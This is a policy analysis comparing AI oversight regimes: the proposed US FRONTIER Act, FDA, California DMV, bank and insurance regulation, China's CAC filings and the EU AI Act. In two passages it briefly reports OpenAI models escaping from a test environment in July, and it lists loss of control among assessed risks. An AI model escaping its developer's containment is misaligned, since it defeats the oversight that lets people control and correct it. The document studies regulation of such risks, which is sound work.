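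Mark and Scher leave aside whether the government would also have to compensate the developer. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. A developer refused permission would probably get nothing, because it would still own the model and could usually change it and apply again. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court denied compensation to traders in eagle feathers who were banned from selling them. A company already selling its model when the law passed would have a better claim than one that began training afterwards.

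For secrets, however, the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a pesticide company could be entitled to compensation if the government disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. A regulator that collected training methods under such a promise and then published them could owe a very large amount. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders provides no compensation for a developer if a court later sets the order aside. The hypothetical laboratory would lose about $1 billion in revenue over 45 days without sales.

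### Whether federal rules would displace state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The auditing category includes any requirement for approval before training or release, so a state could not set up its own licensing system for frontier models. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for minors. The meaning of "new" is unclear. Rep. Trahan's office named California's SB 53 as one of the clause's targets, but that law has been in force since January, so a court might question whether its obligations are new.

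The clause has already changed twice. The June draft restricted state laws for three years, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) describes the July version as a response to early critics. That version is narrower in subject but has no end date. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan has not released the full text, so it is uncertain whether the emergency orders will change too.

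Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. The group's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate is of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, because the act covers only a few developers and $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from an assumed acceleration in AI adoption. At a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

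A federal floor is probably the better choice while nobody knows which rules work, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required four audits a year from auditors it had approved, and federal law required two from federally licensed verifiers, a developer could argue that the state's rule was different but not more protective.

Until Congress acts, the administration has little power to displace state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July that would override conflicting state laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is generally right, because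 an agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

### Where an order has no effect

Withdrawing a model affects only the copies that the developer controls. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind someone who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently.

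The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model and to models that someone later trains largely on its outputs, but this does not add to the people who must obey the order. If the start-up from the earlier example had adapted the banned model for lawyers, its version would be covered, yet the start-up could probably keep running it. The Secretary could issue a separate order to the start-up only if it counted as a frontier developer, which is unclear. A model trained largely on the banned model's outputs the week before the order would not be covered unless the Secretary named it. The Kill Switch Act does not deal with downloaded copies, because it covers only companies that run a model for outside users.

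An order against an American developer would stop it from serving customers abroad as well as at home. People who had stolen a model would ignore any order, and a foreign developer with no American staff or assets could do so too. An American cloud company that hosted the foreign developer's model under a contract with it would have to stop once it knew of the order, but one that had downloaded free weights might not have to.

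The government had a similar problem with nuclear secrets. In 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Within months a newspaper printed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

For open-weight models, the Secretary would therefore have to act before release. The FRONTIER Act would allow that, but it lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so the Secretary might learn of the danger too late. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to notify the department, say, 30 days before they publish any frontier model's weights.

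## AI in industries that already have a regulator

Some American companies already need a regulator's permission before they sell or use AI. A company that sells software to find tumours on scans needs FDA clearance, and a robotaxi company needs permits to operate in California. Banks and insurers can usually start using a model without permission, though examiners may later ask how they checked it.

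### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the maker must submit. Class I covers the simplest products, such as elastic bandages, and the agency generally exempts them from review before sale. Makers of riskier devices use one of the three routes described in FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The counts below are from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, in which Mesko tallied the agency's own list as of September 2026.

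| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | The device is reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 21 (1.3%) |

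The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and 1,230 of them are for radiology. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries.

The 510(k) route avoids much repeated work, but quality can slip a little with each generation until a tool is much worse than the original, which may be the only one anybody examined from scratch. Reviewers can prevent this, as they can with a series of model updates, by comparing each tool with the original as well as its immediate predecessor.

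Most of the published evidence on AI medical devices concerns their accuracy on existing records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found study details for 368 of them. Only six of those studies were randomised trials. Of the 305 devices whose makers reported how they collected their data, 252 relied only on existing records.

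Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to a registered trial. Three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. These figures are undercounts, because the researchers could find only trials that appear in public records, and the FDA sees data that it doesn't publish. Accuracy may be a reasonable test for software that only points out a possible fracture to a radiologist, but it is a weaker test for a tool that guides treatment, since finding more disease does not always help the patient.

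Studies of recalls show less clearly whether limited evidence leads to faulty products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

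*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices and reports a much weaker result. Devices with missing study information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the data were compatible with anything from a 16% lower risk to one 3.5 times as high. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, because a doctor may never learn that the software missed a tumour.

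### Agreeing updates in advance

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain a model after the FDA has cleared it, but a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2020 the agency has let some makers agree on updates with it in advance, and Congress wrote the practice into law in 2022. A maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The maker can then make those changes without another application, though some other changes still require one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

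Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 92% of the 200 collapsed lungs in a test set. A version that met this threshold could go to hospitals immediately; otherwise, the company would have to keep the old version in use. Adding a feature that detects pneumonia would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

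If the test has only 200 cases, a version that really finds 90% of collapsed lungs has about a one in five chance of scoring 92% or more. A company that retrained the software ten times and released the best-scoring version would be even more likely to get inadequate software through the test. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images each time.

These plans suit software that does one job, because the FDA knows in advance what to measure. A frontier developer could use one for routine fixes, but it would be a poor substitute for reviewing a major update, which can bring unexpected abilities.

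### Generative AI in medicine

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The agency has given "breakthrough" status to several tools that draft radiology reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists Cognita's tool, which received the status in March, and Aidoc's, which received it in June. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November. The status helps a company through development and review, but does not let it sell the product.

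In August the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to review such tools. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the agency's proposal to rate their risk on two scales. The first runs from giving general information, through recommending an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explained what asthma is would rate low on both, while one that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would rate high. The agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific recommendation should lower its rating. The warning should count for very little, since a patient can easily ignore it.

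The FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify, because no company can test every question a user might ask. The maker would first give the tool standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour, including whether it refuses to answer when it should. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the tool alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, says the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

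Many of these tools will run on another company's general-purpose model. The maker of the tool would have to show that the finished device works, and the FDA would not evaluate the underlying model separately, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The model's developer could choose whether to file information about it, which would stay confidential to protect trade secrets. Device makers could cite the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

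None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority to act on these ideas. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the document received hundreds of comments. The agency's earlier work on AI began with a discussion paper in 2019, and its main guidance came years later.

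People already use generative AI for health without FDA review. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts some products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice. Ordinary chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, though many people ask them about their health. A company that builds a narrow medical tool therefore faces a longer wait than one that offers a general chatbot, even if patients use both in the same way.

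### Driverless cars in California

American carmakers certify their own cars, but a driverless-car company in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each stage of its work. The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the sequence:

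1. The company tests with a safety driver in the vehicle for at least 50,000 miles.
2. It tests without a driver for another 50,000 miles.
3. It applies for a permit to deploy the vehicles commercially.

Trucks and other heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each testing stage. The company must also show that it can pay damages and submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. DMV staff evaluate the safety case's argument and can consult outside experts. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must give public notice and find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A robotaxi company must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides.

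The mileage requirement can reveal common faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate was no higher, which is 2,500 times the mileage the rules require. The safety case therefore has to use simulation, closed-track tests and analysis of near misses as evidence about fatal crashes.

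The DMV's best-known use of its power to withdraw a permit was in 2023, against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco. That August, the Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise to charge fares at all hours across the city. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

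On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency rather than from Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

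The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and did not first have to prove a defect, as NHTSA would have to if a manufacturer resisted a recall. But it depended on the company for an accurate account of what the car had done, and it learned the missing part only because two agencies talked. A regulator of frontier models would similarly depend on the developer's account of an incident, with fewer witnesses to check it against.

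The 2026 rules give the DMV milder options. It can limit the size of a fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. Companies must also report system failures and hard braking, and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.

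A company must have its permit modified before it makes any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days the cars operate. The FRONTIER Act has no such list, though one is easier to write for cars because a permit can name the roads and conditions. The rules may not last, since the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Banks

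Bank regulators have mostly left banks to check their own models and then examined how well they did it. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury office that supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on these checks, which the Federal Reserve labeled SR 11-7. A model here is a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators told banks to keep a list of their models, have people who had not built a model examine its theory and data, and compare its predictions with what happened.

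Comparing a model's predictions with what happened can be simple. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, give or take 14 by chance. If 260 borrowers default, chance is a poor explanation, and the bank has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed. Examiners could ask for this analysis and criticise a bank that had not done it, but they didn't normally approve models before use. The main exception was some of the models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, which need a regulator's prior approval.

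The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance still broadly covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance and products bought from outside, but failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of both.

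The guidance could therefore cover the hypothetical bank's credit-scoring formula but not the chatbot that uses the laboratory's model to answer customers. Laws on lending discrimination, consumer protection and general soundness still apply to the chatbot, but examiners have no agreed list of what to ask about it. Excluding the newest systems may have been sensible for a document about statistical estimates, but it leaves out the area where banks are probably changing fastest.

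### Insurers

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and many require insurers to file their prices with an explanation of how they set them. Under a law that voters passed in 1988, California must approve home and car insurance rates before insurers can use them. A pricing model can therefore need a regulator's approval even if no law mentions AI, and an insurer that retrains the model may have to file again. A model that sorts claims or answers customers usually needs no such filing.

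For these other uses, regulators mostly rely on their power to demand records. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and roughly half the states have since issued a version of it. During an investigation or examination, a regulator can ask for:

- the insurer's written programme for governing AI, and evidence that it follows the programme;
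- records of the data that a model uses and how the insurer tested it for errors, unfair discrimination and declining accuracy;
- contracts with outside suppliers, and the checks that the insurer made before buying.

The bulletin also encourages insurers to seek contracts that let them audit their suppliers and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. A small insurer is unlikely to get such terms from a leading AI developer. A 2021 Colorado law goes further by requiring insurers to test whether outside data and algorithms discriminate unfairly by race and other protected characteristics. This gives the regulator a specific result to check, which is more useful than a description of the insurer's procedures.

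### Whether sector regulators could cover general-purpose models

At the 2023 Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery favored leaving AI to the existing agencies that regulate particular uses. The FDA is much better placed than a new AI agency to judge whether a draft radiology report is good enough, and bank examiners already know how to recognize a bad loan. These regulators also have power over the companies. For example, California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road without a law on dangerous AI models.

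Industry regulators know much less about AI developers than about the companies they regulate. A hospital-software company may not learn that the developer has changed the model underneath its product, and the FDA would rely on that company for the information. Bank regulators can learn slightly more, because a 1962 law lets them examine firms that perform certain services for banks, such as data processing. It is unclear whether the law covers a company that rents out an AI model, and if it does, it would cover only the service to banks.

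Splitting supervision by industry can also hide a fault shared across industries. Suppose an update makes the laboratory's model give a badly wrong answer once in 10,000 uses, and 40 hospitals, banks and insurers each use it 5,000 times a month. Each would see one such answer every two months on average, and might well dismiss it as chance. Together they would see 20 a month. Someone would have to combine their reports to notice the pattern, and no sector regulator has that job.

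The gap in sector regulation is widest for the dangers that motivate most frontier bills. A chatbot could help someone make a pathogen without any bank, hospital or car company being involved. A model could also escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, when its developer was not using it in a regulated industry. Asking every sector regulator to test for these dangers would multiply the cost without giving any of them the weapons scientists or computers to do it.

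It would work better for one body to examine the general-purpose model for dangerous abilities and weak security, and for sector regulators to judge each product built on it. The FDA's idea of a confidential model file could connect the two reviews if Congress made the file compulsory for the largest developers and opened it to other regulators. The developer would then answer basic questions about training, testing and updates once, instead of separately for every hospital, bank and insurer, and would have to tell all their regulators when the model changed. Each regulator would still need some staff who could understand the file. It would also still need its own tests, because a model that poses no catastrophic risk may be bad at reading X-rays.

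## Review rules in force in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have laws written specifically for AI, while American regulators have mostly reviewed it as part of other products, such as medical devices and cars. In China, a company must complete a government filing before it offers a chatbot to the public. In the EU, companies can release most systems on their own declaration of compliance, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a general-purpose model off the market.

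### Who has to file in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that let other firms' software connect to their model. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as general chatbots, must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates what people publish online.

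Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, describes two routes. A company needs a full filing if it developed its own model, changed the weights of someone else's, or runs an open-weight model itself. It can use a simpler registration if its application only calls a model that the developer has already filed. The company can still use this simpler route if it writes its own instructions for the model, and often if it connects the model to its own documents. Sabio's firm, AppInChina, sells foreign companies help with the process.

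Of the three invented companies, the laboratory would need a full filing in China for its chatbot, and so would the start-up that adapted an open-weight model for lawyers, because it changed the weights. The bank could register its customer chatbot instead, but only if the laboratory had already filed the underlying model in China. The Chinese rule is much stricter on small firms than Europe's one-third guideline, under which the start-up would not count as the developer. But it also covers someone who cheaply strips out a model's safety training and offers the result to the public.

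China generally doesn't require companies to file a system that only their own staff use. Those rules would not have covered the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July, because no member of the public was using them.

### From the provincial office to the national list

A full filing normally goes through these steps:

1. The company asks the CAC office in its province for the current requirements, because no single public checklist covers the whole country.
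2. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment.
3. It submits the assessment with a description of the model, evidence of where the training data came from (licences, contracts, collection records), its user agreement and its procedure for complaints. It also gives officials test accounts, so that they can try the product themselves.
4. The provincial office examines the application and may ask for changes, then passes it to the CAC's national office.
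5. Once the filing is complete, the company gets a number that it must display in the product, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

Sabio says there is no guaranteed processing time, and that a full filing can take several months if the model needs repeated tests or repairs. Filings are often delayed because the safety assessment describes a control the product does not have. Officials can discover this only because they use the product as well as reading the documents. TÜV Rheinland's auditors, by contrast, failed to examine PIP's breast implants.

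Many services also need a separate filing for their algorithms. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that depend on software or servers abroad. The CAC does accept filings from foreign companies, however. In July 2026 it announced seven newly filed services that run on users' own devices, including Apple Intelligence.

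By the end of 2025, companies had completed 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Of these, 446 filings and 330 registrations came in 2025. By 30 June 2026, the totals had reached 988 and 598.

Filings accelerated during 2026. The CAC announced 48 for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 72 for March and April, which leaves 120 for May and June. A regulator that clears 60 services a month cannot examine each one as closely as the FDA examines a new drug. Beijing accounts for about 30% of all filed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

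### What the Chinese tests look for

The technical baseline is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight political and public-order risks, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and pornography;
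- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of personal rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy;
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, which matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

The company builds banks of test questions and has to update them at least once a month. The reference method for the assessment then sets these pass marks:

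| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to questions that cover all 31 risks | 1,000 questions for human checkers and 1,000 for software, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
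| Training data | 4,000 items of each type for human checkers, and 10% of all data for software | At least 96% acceptable to the human checkers and 98% to the software |

The company must also drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The model must answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, while avoiding the eight political risks. In practice, this means giving answers the authorities can accept.

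The standard's 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to the model's raw output, and the service's filters may catch some of those answers. The bigger weakness is that the mark applies to all the risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks, a model that gave a bad answer to every question on three of those risks would get 150 wrong, or 7.5%, and could still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

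The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or hacking, or a model escaping its developer's control. An examiner could fit a recipe for a pathogen under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require testing whether the model can supply one. The tests examine what a model writes, not what it can do with tools. The national cybersecurity standards committee covered weapons and loss of control in its 2025 AI safety framework and published a third version in September 2026, but Morrison Foerster lists that framework among non-mandatory documents.

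The standard's legal force is uncertain. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, although regulators use it in filing. CSET's translators question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, and all four have to pass such tests. A company must repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important".

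### Enforcement in China

In 2026 the CAC made missing filings and registrations one target of a national campaign against irregular AI applications. It can summon a company's managers, order changes, suspend a function or have an app taken down. Yin and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, expect takedowns to fall mainly on unfiled services with many users or illegal content. They also cite the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic text that the AI generated. Because that case concerned the content, it is weak evidence of how severely China punishes a missing filing.

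Companion services that imitate people need a further security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, and app stores must check that these services have complied before listing them. The app-store rule is an inexpensive and sensible way to enforce a filing requirement, because a regulator can monitor the few companies that distribute apps even if it cannot inspect thousands of apps itself.

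### The EU's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is built on the law that already governs toys, lifts and machinery. The maker of such a product checks it against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on it. The product can then be sold throughout the EU, and national authorities check products already on the market.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and classifies two groups of systems as "high-risk". The first group covers systems used in areas where they can seriously affect people's lives, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the running of critical infrastructure. The second covers systems that are safety components of products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or that are such products themselves.

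A company that sells software to rank job applicants would have to identify and reduce the risks, check its training data for errors and bias, keep logs, let a person oversee the system, and show that it is accurate and secure enough. It would document this in a technical file, declare that the software complies, add the CE mark and register the product in an EU database. After sale, it would monitor the software and report serious incidents. No official would need to see the file before customers used the software.

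A company can also conclude that its hiring tool isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. The company must document that judgment and register the system, and authorities can ask for its reasoning. This spares companies a lot of paperwork for harmless tools, but it lets the company with the most to gain decide first whether the rules apply.

Only some makers need a notified body to certify their system:

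| System | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| AI in a product that already needs an outside certifier, such as many medical devices | The certifier, which checks the AI requirements along with the rest |
| AI in a product whose maker may assess it alone by following official standards | The maker, if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements |
| Remote identification of people from their faces, sorting people by biometric data, and emotion recognition | The maker if it follows official standards, and otherwise a certifier |
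| Hiring, credit, education and the other listed uses | The maker |

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, and leaves Europe's standards bodies to write the technical detail. A company that follows their official, or "harmonised", standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. As with the certification basis in Salvador's scheme, somebody still has to write the list of requirements.

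### The 2026 delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the standards were late and many governments were slow to set up the authorities and certifiers that the Act needs. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

| Date | What applies from then |
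| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling deepfakes and telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
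| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before then exempts every later copy of the same type. The job-ranking software could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and avoid the assessment for years. The exemption for public authorities' systems ends in August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then put off improving them, which is bad for software that may have a bias to correct.

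The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay solved little. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the deadlines to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to count on another extension. The fixed dates put pressure on the standards bodies, but if those bodies are late again, companies will have to comply without the detailed guidance whose absence justified the first delay.

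From December 2027, the Commission's AI Office will be responsible for the outside assessment of some high-risk systems, chiefly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The rule excludes most regulated products, so it will mainly affect biometric systems. The Commission will delegate the work to a notified body, which will act on the Commission's behalf although the developer pays. Developers will therefore be unable to choose their own examiners, a practice that the Gujarat pollution experiment helped to correct.

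### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", chiefly those above the EU's compute threshold. Their developers must:

- tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will;
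- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These risks are much closer to the dangers that prompted the American frontier bills than any in the Chinese standard are.

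A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Its signatories normally give the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time they release the model, and usually let outside evaluators test it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to find their own way to prove that they do.

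The developer does not need the Commission's agreement to release a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but nothing in the Act makes a developer wait for the result. The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 come in four parts:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it.
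3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the hypothetical laboratory with $8 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $240 million, or about 11 days' sales. Losing the whole European market would cost much more, so the power to restrict a model is the stronger threat. The AI Office also supervises chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model. For these systems, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues, which for this laboratory would be at most $1.1 million a day.

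The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set, whose recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

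The Commission has linked its action to the summer's security incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will depend heavily on outside experts and the developer's own systems to evaluate a model.

### The two systems side by side

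| | China: public generative AI | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers review | Offering the service to the public | The use, such as hiring, or the product it goes into | Training compute, or a decision by the Commission |
| Who decides | The CAC | Usually the maker; a certifier for some products and biometric systems | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes |
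| Whether release waits | Yes, often for months | Only for the maker's or certifier's assessment, once the rules apply | No |
| Main evidence | The company's tests against numerical pass marks, and officials' own use of the product | A technical file, and standards that are still late | The developer's evaluations and risk assessment |
| What happens on failure | No lawful launch; suspension or takedown if the service is already running | No CE mark; later, withdrawal from sale and fines | Orders to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fines |
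| Weapons, hacking and loss of control | No required tests | Not the main concern | Yes |

China makes companies wait before releasing a model but does not test for the most severe dangers, while the EU requires developers to assess those dangers but still lets them release the model. Combining the two approaches would require a stricter pass mark as well as new questions in China's test banks. A 90% pass mark is tolerable for offensive remarks, but a model that helped with one in ten requests for a pathogen would be a disaster. The Chinese government also uses its filing system to control political speech, and copying that part in the United States would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

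### What the rules have achieved so far

The Chinese figures show that a government can put hundreds of AI services a year through compulsory review and that companies will comply, but not that the services are safer as a result. The CAC announces the services that complete filing but not how many it turns away, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate or tell how many products improved because of the review.

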